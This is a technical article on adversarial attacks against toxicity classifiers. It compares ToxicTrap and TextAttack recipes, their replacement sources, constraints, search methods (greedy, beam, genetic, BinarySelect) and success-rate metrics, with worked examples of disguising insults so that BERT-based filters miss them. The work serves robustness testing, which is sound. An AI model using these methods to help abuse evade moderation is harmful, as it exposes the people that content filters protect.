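The masked model's replacements lost the original insult or complaint every time. Bespalov and colleagues concluded from examples like these that GloVe was the best of the three. They chose the examples themselves, so the table shows types of error but not how often they occur.

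Even rare errors can matter a lot, because a greedy search keeps the candidate that raises the benign score most, which is often the word that removes the insult. In the third row, the altered tweet has a score of 0.520 with "moron" and 0.915 with "child" (presumably the benign class's share). If a list of 20 candidates contains 19 insults and one harmless word, the search is likely to choose the harmless word.

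### Why ToxicTrap uses 20 neighbours

Bespalov and colleagues compared the sources of replacement words while keeping the search method and constraints fixed and character edits switched off. Query counts are averages per attacked text.

| Source of replacements | Binary model: success | Binary model: queries | Tweet model: success | Tweet model: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 5 neighbours | 86.04% | 30.55 | 33.65% | 21.82 |
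| GloVe, 20 neighbours | 96.75% | 41.87 | 66.70% | 41.06 |
| GloVe, 50 neighbours | 98.38% | 64.17 | 69.99% | 81.14 |
| WordNet | 89.59% | 34.87 | 56.66% | 32.08 |
| Masked model, 20 predictions | 93.29% | 39.57 | 65.23% | 33.66 |

Success rates on the multilabel model were within two points of those on the binary model, and the sources ranked in the same order. The order also stayed the same on all three models when the researchers repeated the comparison with two other ways of ranking words.

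They recommend 20 neighbours because using more adds many queries but raises the success rate only slightly. On the binary model, going from 5 to 20 neighbours raised the success rate by 10.7 points and took about 11 more queries per text. Going from 20 to 50 raised it by only 1.6 points and took another 22 queries. On the tweets, the first increase almost doubled the success rate, while the second added 3.3 points and almost doubled the number of queries.

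A longer list also includes words further from the original in meaning. In a tweet about "lady Templars", the recipe with 20 neighbours replaced a derogatory word for gay people with another one, but the recipe with 50 replaced it with "cheerful". This is a second reason to prefer 20, although Bespalov and colleagues base their case only on success and queries. They also say the two settings often gave similar examples.

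The success rates don't show which source is best, because they include texts that are no longer toxic. The masked model beats WordNet on both datasets, but some of its lead may come from replacements like "child" and "members". It is also slower than its query count suggests, because BERT has to run each time to produce candidates. When words were ranked by deleting each one in turn, the attack on the tweets took 865 seconds with the masked model and 659 seconds with 50 GloVe neighbours, even though the masked model needed fewer than half as many queries.

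ToxicTrap's recommended recipe also includes character edits, such as swapped letters and lookalike symbols. Adding them raised the attack's success rate from 96.75% to 99.27% on the binary model and from 66.70% to 72.23% on the tweets.

### Part of speech and sentence similarity

The recommended recipe has three constraints. A replacement must have the same part of speech as the original word, the whole text must stay similar to the seed according to a sentence encoder, and the attack may change at most 10% of the words.

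The part-of-speech rule mainly protects grammar. In the tweet about the concert tour, the recipe without the rule replaced the vulgar adjective with the noun "bollocks", and the recipe with the rule chose "lousy". Bespalov and colleagues compared attacks with and without the rule for three ways of ranking words on each of the three models. These are the results for the recommended ranking method:

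| Victim model | Success without rule | Success with rule | Queries without rule | Queries with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 99.32% | 99.27% | 55.11 | 47.62 |
| Multilabel | 98.75% | 98.75% | 57.08 | 49.38 |
| Tweets | 72.38% | 72.23% | 58.99 | 48.04 |

Across the nine comparisons, the rule reduced queries by 13% to 23% and changed the success rate by at most 0.4 points. It saves queries because the attack discards unsuitable candidates before the victim model scores them. The success rate rose slightly in two comparisons. This can happen because a greedy search picks one word at a time and doesn't revise earlier choices, so excluding a word that looks best at an early step sometimes leads to a better result.

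The rule might hinder an attack more if the attack uses only synonyms. All these runs also allowed character edits, so when the rule rejected a synonym, the search could misspell the word instead.

A replacement word can match the original's part of speech and still change the meaning. In one of the bad examples that Zhu and colleagues found in ToxicTrap's output, "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state!" became "We have capable geeks running Seattle and this state!" Both replacements have the right part of speech, but they remove the insult.

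The sentence encoder is supposed to catch such changes. It turns each text into a vector, and ToxicTrap requires an angular similarity of at least 0.84 between the two vectors. Angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the vectors in radians, so the limit allows an angle of up to about 29 degrees, or a cosine of at least about 0.88. This threshold can't be compared directly with that of TextBugger, an attack that mixes misspellings with synonyms, because TextBugger requires a cosine of at least 0.8, which allows an angle of up to about 37 degrees.

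The 0.84 threshold seems to come from a programming error. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, TextFooler's original program was meant to require an angular similarity of 0.5 but left out the division by π. Correcting the formula while keeping the program's behaviour gives a threshold of 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.841. ToxicTrap uses the same encoder, measure and threshold, so its 0.84 probably has the same origin. Nothing in this history suggests that 0.84 marks the point where readers notice a change of meaning or where an insult disappears.

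Two other settings in TextAttack's version of TextFooler weaken the check. It compares each new text with the previous version instead of the seed, so the text can drift further from the seed with every swap. It also uses a 15-word window and apparently skips shorter texts. If ToxicTrap kept these settings, which its paper doesn't specify, many tweets would have had no similarity check. The Seattle comment has nine words, so it may have passed because the encoder rated "capable geeks" as close enough to "incompetent idiots", or because the check never ran.

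### A 10% cap and an average of 20%

On the Jigsaw comments, ToxicTrap changed an average of 7% to 9% of the words, depending on the search method, which is within its 10% cap. On the tweets, the average was between 18.8% and 24.1%, so the program must have allowed more than 10% on short texts. Bespalov and colleagues don't comment on the difference.

Rounding explains only part of why the reported averages exceed the 10% limit. TextAttack's *Max Perturb Words Constraints* code rounds 10% of the text's length up to a whole number of words, so an attack may change one word of a five-word text, which is 20%. But texts longer than five words can't go above 18.2% (two words out of eleven), so very short tweets would have to be common to produce the reported averages. The average share on tweets was even higher, at 33%, for a classifier hardened by adversarial training. Rounding alone would allow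 that only if the typical text had about three words.

A percentage cap works much better with a minimum allowance. TextAttack has a second version of the cap that lets the tester set how many words the attack may always change, whatever the percentage. The default is one word, but the *A2T* recipe allows changes to 10% of the words or four words, whichever is greater. The table shows the effect.

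| Words in text | Changes allowed: 10%, rounded up | Changes allowed: 10%, minimum of four |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 (11%) | 4 (44%) |
| 12 | 2 (17%) | 4 (33%) |
| 20 | 2 (10%) | 4 (20%) |
| 60 | 6 (10%) | 6 (10%) |

Both Amazon papers describe the caps for A2T and ToxicTrap as less than 10% of words, without mentioning A2T's minimum. ToxicTrap therefore probably has the same minimum. The Seattle comment supports this, because the attack changed two of its nine words, and a 10% cap rounded up would have allowed only one. This is an inference from published code and examples, and some of the runs may instead have had no working cap.

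A tester should be able to settle the question easily by counting the changed words in the short texts, because Zhu and colleagues released their filtered examples with the recipe, constraints and seed text for each one. If ToxicTrap's examples never have more than four changes in texts of up to 40 words, the minimum is the explanation.

The 10% figure fairly describes attacks on long comments but not on tweets, because four changes in a 12-word tweet could replace nearly every word that carries meaning.

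### Why success rates under different limits can't be compared

A small difference in the limit can greatly change how many texts the search may consider. In the earlier 20-word example, raising the limit from two changed words to four increases the number of versions from about 76,000 to about 784 million. A greedy search tests only a tiny fraction of them, but the higher limit allows it to take two more steps.

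In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) attacked a BERT model that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They used the kind of greedy search that ToxicTrap recommends and changed only the source of replacements and the constraints. The attack succeeded 33.2% of the time with counter-fitted GloVe neighbours, 55.3% with WordNet, and 92.3% with HowNet, another dictionary database. When they kept the GloVe setting fixed and tried ten search methods, including one that changed words in random order, success ranged from 29.9% to 47.2%. In this experiment, what counted as a valid change affected success more than the search method did.

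In those results, WordNet did much better than GloVe, the reverse of what ToxicTrap found with 20 neighbours. Different constraints may explain this, since Yoo and colleagues required GloVe replacements to pass an additional word-similarity test and used a different sentence-level test for WordNet. A finding that one source of synonyms is stronger than another therefore applies only to the constraints used in the comparison.

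The recipes that Zhu and colleagues ran differ in nearly all these respects. DeepWordBug, the only one in the table not yet described, just misspells words.

| Recipe | Replacements | Stated cap on changed words | Sentence similarity | Part-of-speech match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicTrap, 20 variants | Synonyms, character edits or both | 10% | Angular, 0.84 | In some variants |
| A2T | 20 GloVe neighbours or masked model | 10% | Cosine, 0.9 | Yes |
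| TextFooler | 50 GloVe neighbours | None | Angular, 0.84 | Yes |
| TextBugger | 5 GloVe neighbours and character edits | None | Cosine, 0.8 | No |
| PWWS | WordNet | None | None | No |
| DeepWordBug | Character edits | None, but fewer than 30 character edits | None | No |

TextFooler produced 91,858 raw adversarial examples and A2T produced 36,634. Both can draw on counter-fitted GloVe vectors, but TextFooler has more candidates and no cap on changed words, so the totals don't show that its search is better. PWWS has no special constraints but produced only 47,558, probably in part because WordNet offers fewer candidates per word.

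Other TextAttack recipes have looser limits still. The library's version of BERT-Attack allows changes to 40% of the words, and a recipe based on work by Kuleshov and colleagues allows 50%. BERT-Attack's creators told the library's developers that their limit hardly matters because most attacks need only a few changes, and that it mainly saves queries on very hard texts. That may be true for a weak classifier, but more texts are hard to attack when the classifier is robust, so the limit can then determine much of the success rate.

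For this reason, TextAttack's developers advise against comparing its ready-made recipes directly. A tester who wants to compare two classifiers should run the same recipe on both, with the same number of candidates and the same thresholds. The tester should also record settings that papers tend to omit, such as the minimum number of changes and whether the similarity check skips short texts. Success rates at two or three levels of strictness are more informative than a single rate. If success falls from 95% to 30% when the cap on changed words drops from four to one, most of the successes depended on rewriting a large part of the text.

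### Replacements from evasive posts and language models

All three of ToxicTrap's sources of replacement words come from general language, but people who evade filters have their own vocabulary. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) tried to capture that vocabulary in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*. They argue that ordinary synonym substitution should fail on offensive text because it introduces milder words and loses the meaning.

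The researchers started with 13 million deleted tweets and removed those that any of four offensive-language classifiers flagged. The remaining 8.5 million probably included many tweets that users or moderators had reported but software had missed, although people also delete tweets for other reasons. The researchers then trained existing GloVe vectors further on these tweets. They call the resulting vectors context-aware, meaning that the vectors reflect the kind of text they were trained on. Each word still has the same vector in every sentence.

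For each word it replaces, the attack takes the 20 nearest neighbours and tries them in order of similarity. It stops at the first one that gets past a surrogate classifier, which stands in for the real target. This should preserve more of the meaning than taking the best-scoring candidate, because the attack tries a more distant word only when the closer ones have failed.

The new vectors did bring evasive words closer to offensive ones. When Rusert and colleagues looked up a set of offensive words, the first evasive neighbour ranked 11th on average in the original vectors and third in the new ones. The effect on classifiers was less consistent. Two of the five targets, NULI and vradivchev, were classifiers based on BERT. Before the attack, NULI caught 61% of the offensive tweets in the test set. With vradivchev as the surrogate, the original vectors cut this by 28 points and the new ones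 by 39. With NULI as the surrogate, vradivchev's 69% fell by 41 points with the original vectors and 46 with the new ones. Averaged over all surrogates, however, the new vectors were better only against NULI. They made no difference against vradivchev and did slightly worse against the other three targets, which included Perspective and a simple list of offensive words.

These figures measure the drop in accuracy after a transfer attack, so they can't be compared with ToxicTrap's success rates, which come from attacking the victim model directly. They still suggest that a tester with access to missed or reported posts could find replacements there that a general thesaurus lacks.

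More recent work also uses large language models to write the altered text. *HateBench* (2025) covers attacks on characters, words and whole sentences. In the sentence-level attack, a language model paraphrases the whole post. A paraphrase can change word order and grammar as well as vocabulary, so it needs no list of synonyms. Because its words can't be matched one by one with those of the seed text, sentence similarity is the only one of ToxicTrap's three constraints that a tester could still apply directly.

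## Searching for the words to change

The search method determines which of the allowed texts the attack sends to the classifier. Trying them all is impractical even for a short post. A text of W words with T possible replacements for each word has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, or about 38 billion for 8 words and 20 replacements per word. ToxicTrap's run on tweets made roughly 220 queries a second, judging by its total time and average query count. At that speed, trying every version of an eight-word sentence would take more than five years.

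*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proved that finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard in general. No known method is guaranteed to quickly find the best text for every classifier, so attacks use shortcuts that usually find a good one.

### Greedy search

Plain greedy search makes whichever single change helps most at the moment and never takes it back:

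1. Score every text that differs from the current one by one allowed replacement.
2. Keep the text with the highest guiding score, which for a binary classifier is the benign score.
3. Stop if that text meets the goal. Otherwise, return to step 1 and consider only the words that are still unchanged.

The first round takes up to W × T queries, the second up to (W − 1) × T, and so on. If the search changes every word, the total is up to T × W(W + 1)/2, so the number of queries grows with W²T.

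ToxicTrap and most other word-substitution attacks use a cheaper version, greedy search with word importance ranking, which fixes the order of the words at the start:

1. Measure how much each word of the seed text matters to the score, and sort the words by importance.
2. Take the most important word that the search has not yet tried, and score each allowed replacement for it.
3. Keep the best replacement, and stop if the text meets the goal.
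4. Otherwise, go to the next word. Give up when the words or the permitted changes run out.

Ranking usually takes one query per word, and testing a word's T possible replacements takes up to T more, so the number of queries for a comment of W words grows with WT. For a 100-word comment with 20 replacements per word, the worst case is about 2,100 queries, compared with 101,000 for plain greedy search.

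Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode for the ranked version needs two changes. As printed, the search ends when it reaches a word with no allowed replacement, instead of skipping to the next word. It also keeps the best replacement for a word even if that replacement lowers the score.

### A worked example

If a binary classifier gives the sentence "The referee was a complete idiot last night" a benign score of 0.08, the attack has to raise that score above 0.5.

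The search first scores the original sentence, which takes one query. It then hides each of the eight words in turn behind a placeholder that the model treats as an unknown word. Hiding "idiot" raises the benign score to 0.81, hiding "complete" raises it to 0.14, and hiding any other word has a smaller effect. After these nine queries, "idiot" ranks first.

Next, the search tries three replacements for "idiot". "Moron" scores 0.22, "fool" 0.31 and "dope" 0.46. None succeeds, so the search keeps "dope" and moves on to "complete". With "dope" in place, "thorough" gives 0.49 and "total" gives 0.53. The attack succeeds after 14 queries with "The referee was a total dope last night", which is still an insult.

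The attack changed two of the eight words, or 25%. A strict 10% cap would forbid that, and rounding the cap up to one word would have stopped the attack at 0.46. With a minimum allowance of four words, the attack counts as a success.

### Four ways to rank words

Bespalov and colleagues compared four measures of importance:

- Unknown-token ranking uses the change in score when the placeholder hides the word, as in the example. "Idiot" gets 0.81 − 0.08 = 0.73, and "complete" gets 0.06.
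- Deletion ranking uses the change in score when the word is missing altogether.
- Weighted saliency multiplies the unknown-token value by the largest gain that any replacement for the word achieves. For "idiot", this is 0.73 × (0.46 − 0.08), or about 0.28.
- Gradient ranking calculates how sensitive the model's error is to each number in the word's vector, and adds up the absolute values.

Unknown-token and deletion ranking measure what happens when a word disappears, but the attack has to replace the word with something similar. A classifier might depend heavily on "idiot" and score all its synonyms as equally toxic. The search would then use its first queries, and perhaps one of its permitted changes, on a word that it can't usefully alter. Weighted saliency avoids this because a word without useful replacements gets a value near zero, but it requires the search to try every replacement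 for every word before making the first change.

Gradient ranking requires white-box access, while the other three need only scores.

All four rankings are based on the seed text and are never updated, even if changing the first word makes another word more or less important. Plain greedy search accounts for such changes because it re-evaluates every unchanged word in each round.

### Beam and genetic search

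Beam search is a greedy search that keeps several texts at once. In each round, it scores every one-word change to each text it is carrying and keeps the best b, where b is the beam width. In the referee example, a search with a width of two could carry forward both "dope" (0.46) and "fool" (0.31). If "total fool" scored 0.60, the beam search would find it, but a greedy search would already have discarded "fool". The number of texts to score grows with b × W² × T.

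Genetic search starts from a population of altered copies of the text. Yoo and colleagues tested a version with 60 copies, each with one randomly chosen word replaced by its best candidate. The search then picks pairs of copies, favouring those with high scores, combines each pair's words into a new text, and changes one more random word in it. It repeats this for up to 20 generations. With 20 replacements per word, a failed attack could use about 24,000 queries. Particle swarm optimisation also works on a population, but steers each copy towards its own best version so far and the best version of any copy.

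### What ToxicTrap's comparison shows

Bespalov and colleagues ran the four rankings, genetic search and beam search against each of their victim models. All runs used the same constraints, and the replacements were 20 GloVe neighbours plus character edits. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Search | Binary model | Multilabel model | Tweet model |
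|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, gradient ranking | 98.72% (27) | 97.72% (30) | 67.56% (50) |
| Greedy, deletion ranking | 99.21% (48) | 98.63% (50) | 71.46% (48) |
| Greedy, unknown-token ranking | 99.27% (48) | 98.75% (49) | 72.23% (48) |
| Greedy, weighted saliency | 99.19% (407) | 98.51% (420) | 74.71% (179) |
| Genetic | 92.67% (846) | 88.91% (877) | 80.49% (1,026) |
| Beam | 99.68% (659) | 99.54% (756) | 90.07% (442) |

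They conclude that greedy search is preferable and recommend unknown-token ranking. This is hard to dispute for the two models trained on Jigsaw comments. Beam search raises the success rate by less than one percentage point and needs about 14 or 15 times as many queries. Genetic search needs more queries than greedy search and succeeds less often, probably because it picks words at random and most words in a long comment have little effect on the toxicity score.

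On the tweets, however, beam search succeeded 90% of the time and the recommended search 72%. The attacks covered 1,973 tweets, so the recommended search failed on about 550, and beam search must have succeeded on at least 350 of those. Beam search changed slightly fewer words on average (18.8%, compared with 19.4%), so its extra successes didn't come from heavier rewriting. It was slower, but the whole run still took only 49 minutes, compared with seven for the recommended search.

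A failed greedy attack shows only that one quick search found nothing, and a more thorough search might still succeed. This hardly matters for an easy target, because greedy search succeeds on almost every text. On a harder target, greedy search can make a classifier look much more robust than it is, and a tester is most likely to trust a low success rate when the classifier has just been hardened. A sensible compromise is to run greedy search on every text, then run beam search on the texts where it fails.

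Gradient ranking roughly halves the number of queries on the Jigsaw models. It saves no queries on the tweets, where it ranks words less well, so the search has to go further down the list and changes 24% of the words. On the multilabel model, it takes slightly longer than unknown-token ranking despite making fewer queries, because computing gradients also takes time.

The case for weighted saliency is weak. In 15 further comparisons that allowed only synonyms, it had a higher success rate than unknown-token ranking 13 times, but never by more than 1.4 points, and it used two to ten times as many queries.

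### How much the order of the words matters

ToxicTrap's comparison has no control for what ranking contributes. Yoo and colleagues ran one, a search that takes words in random order but otherwise works like the ranked searches. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, and kept the replacements and constraints fixed within each comparison. Their texts were Yelp reviews, one-sentence film reviews and, for BERT only, pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one follows from the other. With three sources of replacements, this gave 15 settings, none of which involved toxicity.

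These are the results for BERT on the film reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets:

| Search | GloVe | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 53.4% (24) |
| Unknown-token ranking | 17.8% (28) | 53.6% (58) | 55.6% (40) |
| Weighted saliency | 21.0% (41) | 73.6% (205) | 58.2% (71) |
| Plain greedy | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 59.4% (69) |
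| Beam, width 8 | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 65.8% (303) |
| Genetic | 21.8% (516) | 80.0% (1,670) | 65.6% (1,063) |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) | 65.4% (2,078) |

Changing words in random order had a success rate within 3.3 percentage points of unknown-token ranking's in all ten settings that used GloVe or WordNet. With HowNet, the gap ranged from 2.5 to 20 points. So most of a ranked attack's success comes from the replacements and the freedom to keep changing words, and less comes from identifying which words matter.

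These attacks had no cap on changed words, so a search that began with irrelevant words could continue until it reached the relevant ones. Among texts that every method attacked successfully, random order changed more words than unknown-token ranking in all 15 settings. On the Yelp reviews with HowNet replacements, for example, random order changed 7.5% of the words in BERT's input, compared with 4.7% for the ranked search. Under a cap of one or two words, a random-order search would often run out of changes before it reached the insult. Ranking should therefore matter more for ToxicTrap than it did here, particularly as the toxicity of a short post often depends on one or two words. Adding a random-order run to a toxicity test would be an easy way to check this.

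The results also suggest that beam search may have done so well on the tweets mainly because it avoids the ranked search's fixed order. In 12 of the 15 settings, that order was the ranked search's main weakness, since switching to plain greedy search raised the success rate more than then widening the beam to eight did. For BERT on film reviews with HowNet, the switch added 25 points and the wider beam another 2.6. ToxicTrap's comparison doesn't include plain greedy search, so it can't show whether the same is true for toxicity, but a tester can find out by setting the beam width to one.

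Plain greedy search can take fewer queries than a search that ranks the words first. On the sentence pairs with GloVe replacements, it needed 7 queries per success, while unknown-token ranking needed 22. The constraints had left so few candidates that trying them all took fewer queries than ranking the words.

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for anything much longer. By that rule, beam search would be the choice for tweets. Yanjun Qi is an author of both that paper and ToxicTrap, but ToxicTrap's general recommendation doesn't depend on text length.

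Other researchers have also found that greedy search does worse on short texts, though they disagree about how much. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*, Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021) compared several searches using the same synonyms. On long film reviews, the greedy attack PWWS succeeded against BERT 94.7% of the time and their beam search 100%. On sentence pairs, which averaged eight words, the figures were 45.1% and 79.7%. On the same sentence-pair dataset, Yoo and colleagues found that PWWS's ranking and beam search differed by less than four points with every source of replacements. The two papers used different constraints and implementations, so the larger gap may not be due to the search alone.

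Beam search needs fewer queries if it keeps the ranking of words by importance. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) goes through the words in that order and carries ten texts forward at each step, including the best from the previous step. The number of queries then grows with b × W × T instead of b × W² × T. On film reviews, the attack used about 650 queries per text against BERT, compared with 114 for TextFooler and more than 5,000 for particle swarm. It succeeded on 97.9% of the texts and TextFooler on 90.5%, although some of the difference may come from BeamAttack's richer set of replacements.

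### When greedy choices are nearly optimal

There is a mathematical reason why greedy search might work well. Let f(S) be the highest benign score that an attack can reach by changing only the words in the set S. The function is submodular if changes have diminishing returns, so that a word adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger one containing it:

f(A ∪ {w}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {w}) − f(B) whenever A is a subset of B and w is not in B.

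Lei and colleagues point out that f never decreases as S grows, because the attack can always leave a word unchanged. If such a function is also submodular, a classical theorem guarantees that plain greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with the same number of changes.

That doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Suppose the referee sentence starts at 0.08 and the best pair of changes would raise it to 0.90, a gain of 0.82. Greedy search is certain to gain at least 0.52 and reach 0.60, which is enough for the attack to succeed. If the best pair reached only 0.70, the guaranteed score would be about 0.47, and the search could fail even though a successful text existed. The theorem also assumes that the search finds the best combination of replacements for each set of words, whereas a practical attack leaves its earlier replacements in place. It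 doesn't cover a search that ranks the words only once.

Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular, under strong conditions, for two kinds of network, neither of which resembles DistilBERT or HateBERT. One is a simplified convolutional network that processes non-overlapping groups of words and has no softmax layer. The other is a recurrent network whose entire memory of the text is a single number.

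Submodularity probably fails in most attacks on toxicity classifiers, because a toxic seed text starts with a low benign score, where the sigmoid curve is almost flat. Suppose its raw benign score is −5 and each of three changes adds 2. The benign score then goes from 0.007 to 0.05, 0.27 and 0.73, so each change adds more than the one before, whereas submodularity requires diminishing returns. Greedy search still finds the best changes in this case, because they contribute independently to the raw score and the sigmoid doesn't alter which text scores highest. Submodularity is sufficient for greedy search to do well, but not necessary.

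Cases where the words themselves interact are harder. In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) measured one such interaction in a BERT model trained on film reviews. Introducing the replacement "get" raised the score for the wrong label by 2.92 millionths on its own, and by 4.77 millionths if the attack had already introduced "cinema". The flat part of the curve can't fully explain this difference, because it remains after conversion to raw scores, where the two gains are about 0.11 and 0.16. Greedy search may still work despite such interactions. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the problem may be approximately submodular for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT.

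### Insults that hide each other

Ranking words by the effect of hiding each one can fail completely when a text contains two insults. Suppose "That clown is an idiot" has a benign score of 0.03. Hiding only "clown" raises the score to 0.04, and hiding only "idiot" raises it to 0.05, because the other insult remains. Hiding both raises it to 0.85. Measured separately, the two most important words appear to have almost no effect, and chance variation could rank "That" above either of them. Beam search has the same problem in its first round, when all the candidates have similar scores. If the classifier's interface rounds scores to one decimal place, even these small differences disappear.

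A greedy search may still replace both insults eventually if it is allowed enough changes, but with a cap of two, it has to pick both insults without being able to use the scores to find them.

One solution is to change several words at once. Lei and colleagues use gradients to choose five words, then try combinations of replacements for them. Against a convolutional network, with changes to at most 20% of the words, this method succeeded on 45.4% of news articles, compared with 28.4% for a greedy search that changed one word at a time, and took about a fifth of the time. But the victim model's predictions contained random noise, which made the effect of a single word hard to detect, and Lei and colleagues think this partly explains the result. With 15 replacements for each of five words, there could be about a million combinations to score, so the method relies on strict filters that leave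 few candidates.

Liu and colleagues instead use a local search, which at each step can replace another word, restore an original word, or exchange one replacement for a different one, depending on which move raises the score most. It can therefore undo a pointless early change once the insults have been replaced. They found that greedy search, which can only add changes, consistently had a lower success rate. Local search also has its own guarantee, which doesn't require submodularity but weakens as the interactions between words become stronger.

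A third approach, *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), reverses the measurement by looking for a small group of words that is enough to preserve the classifier's decision when other words are hidden at random. In a film review containing the words "great character interaction", keeping "great" didn't preserve the positive label often enough, but keeping "great" and "character" did. The attack then replaces the words in that group and, if this fails, moves on to the words that came closest to being included.

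Applied to "That clown is an idiot", this test would rank both insults highly, because keeping either one should keep the text flagged. It needs only the predicted label, so it works where ordinary ranking can't. It requires repeated sampling, which PivotAttack limits by concentrating its queries on the groups whose ranking is still uncertain. Liang and colleagues report that PivotAttack, with a budget of 100 queries per text, had higher success rates than seven earlier label-only attacks on tasks that didn't include toxicity.

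### Spending fewer queries

When a classifier returns scores, the first place to reduce queries is the word ranking, which normally takes one query per word before the attack changes anything. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) replaces the ranking with a binary search. The method deletes the first half of the text, then the second half instead, and selects the half whose deletion changes the score more. It splits that half in two and repeats the test until one word is left. Finding the first word in a text of W words takes about 2 × log₂(W) queries, and the method stores the scores to reuse in the search for the next word.

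This takes six queries instead of eight for the eight words about the referee, and 14 instead of 128 for a text of 128 words. The total number of queries in an attack falls by much less, because the search still has to try replacements and the method sometimes picks the wrong word. The next table compares the method with deletion ranking against BERT, with at most 15 changed words per text. The success rates follow from the accuracies that Ghosh and Rusert report before and after each attack, and the figures in brackets are average numbers of queries.

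| Texts | Average length | Deletion ranking | BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 157 words | 52.6% (222) | 47.1% (150) |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 words | 44.4% (317) | 28.5% (173) |
| AG News stories | 43 words | 37.1% (125) | 35.3% (127) |

On the IMDB reviews, the method cuts the number of queries by almost half but also cuts the number of successful attacks by more than a third. It saves no queries on the news stories, and tweets are even shorter, so there is little reason to use it on them. The method can also miss a pair of insults, as a ranking can. If both are in the same half of the text, deleting that half reveals them, but if each half contains one, deleting either half has little effect.

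Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, use splitting only in the early stages. Once a segment is down to 10% of the text, their hybrid method tests its words one by one. Another version starts by finding the most influential sentence. On IMDB reviews, the sentence version reduced the average number of queries per successful attack on DistilBERT by 15%, from 425 to 362, with a success rate of 98% instead of 99%. The paper's headline reduction of up to 25.82% seems to use BinarySelect as the baseline, since its example starts from BinarySelect's figure of 484 queries.

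The saving varies a lot between models. With the best hybrid setting on the same reviews, it was about 28% for GPT-2 but only about 3% for Llama 3. On film reviews averaging 20 words, the word-by-word hybrid cut the count for DistilBERT from 50 to 38, and the attack succeeded almost as often. This makes it more promising than BinarySelect for short posts, although nobody seems to have tried it on a toxicity classifier.

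Research on label-only attacks has also tried to reduce the number of queries. *LBA* (2026) samples candidate texts to avoid exploring the whole search space, and reports better results than earlier label-only attacks across six language models and four datasets. Using fewer queries matters most when attacking a service that limits them. For someone testing their own classifier, a stronger search is usually worth the extra queries.

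## Measuring the success rate on classifiers the tester controls

ToxicTrap's recommended recipe succeeded in 99.27% of attacks on the binary model, 98.75% on the multilabel model and 72.23% on the tweet model. These percentages exclude abuse that the models already missed without an attack.

### What the rate is a share of

Bespalov and colleagues attack only toxic texts that the victim model has classified correctly, and divide the number of successful attacks by the number of attacks. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* calculates the rate the same way in an example that runs a misspelling attack against an LSTM on 200 film reviews. The attack skipped the 43 reviews that the model had already misclassified and succeeded on 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5%. Dividing by all 200 reviews would have given 64%. The model classified 29 of the 200 reviews correctly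 both before and after the attack, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5%.

If all the texts are toxic, accuracy under attack is the same as recall under attack. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, so

recall under attack = recall × (1 − attack success rate).

ToxicTrap's appendix reports the percentage of toxic test texts attacked for each model, which provides the missing recall. The numbers of texts below are calculated from these percentages.

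| Victim model | Toxic test texts | Attacked | Success rate | Still flagged after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 8,909 | 59.76% (5,324) | 99.27% | 0.4% (39) |
| Multilabel | 8,909 | 65.46% (5,832) | 98.75% | 0.8% (73) |
| Tweets | 2,042 | 96.62% (1,973) | 72.23% | 26.8% (548) |

The binary model's other results support reading the attacked share as recall, though the paper doesn't call it that. The model's macro-averaged recall of 0.794 is the mean of its recall on toxic and on benign comments. If its recall on toxic comments is 0.598, its recall on benign comments must be about 0.990, and these two values imply an F1 score close to the reported one.

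For the other two models, a "correct" prediction could mean that the model flagged the text, or that it chose exactly the right class or set of labels. The first meaning seems more likely, because the second would imply a serious fault in the tweet model. Its macro-averaged recall is 0.710 over three classes, so if it had put 96.62% of the toxic tweets in the right class, it could have recognised at most about 61% of the harmless ones. Under either meaning, each model flagged at least the share of toxic texts shown in the table.

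Recall under attack is a worst case in which every abusive post has been through the search. If only a share p of abusive posts has, recall is the original recall × (1 − p × success rate). With one abusive comment in 20 altered this way, the binary model's recall would fall from 59.8% to 56.8%. In that case, the 40% of toxic comments the model misses without any attack are a much bigger problem. The formula also counts every success as an evasion, even when the altered text is no longer toxic.

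### How a weak classifier can post a low rate

A classifier can look more robust by catching less abuse, because the success rate counts only attacks on texts that the classifier originally flagged. Suppose three abusive comments score 0.95, 0.70 and 0.65, and an attack can lower these scores no further than 0.85, 0.55 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags all three originals and the attack succeeds on one, so the success rate is 33% and two comments stay flagged. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.8, the classifier flags only the first comment and the attack on it fails, so the success rate falls to zero even though only one of the three comments stays flagged.

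Recall under attack doesn't have this problem, because raising the threshold can never increase it. But like the success rate, it doesn't measure false alarms, so a tester also needs to report the share of benign texts that the classifier flags.

### Why the tweet model held out better

The recommended recipe failed on 28% of the tweets it attacked and about 1% of the comments. The choice of seed texts probably doesn't explain the difference. The binary model detected only 60% of the toxic comments, presumably the more blatant ones, which should have been harder to disguise than a nearly complete set of toxic tweets.

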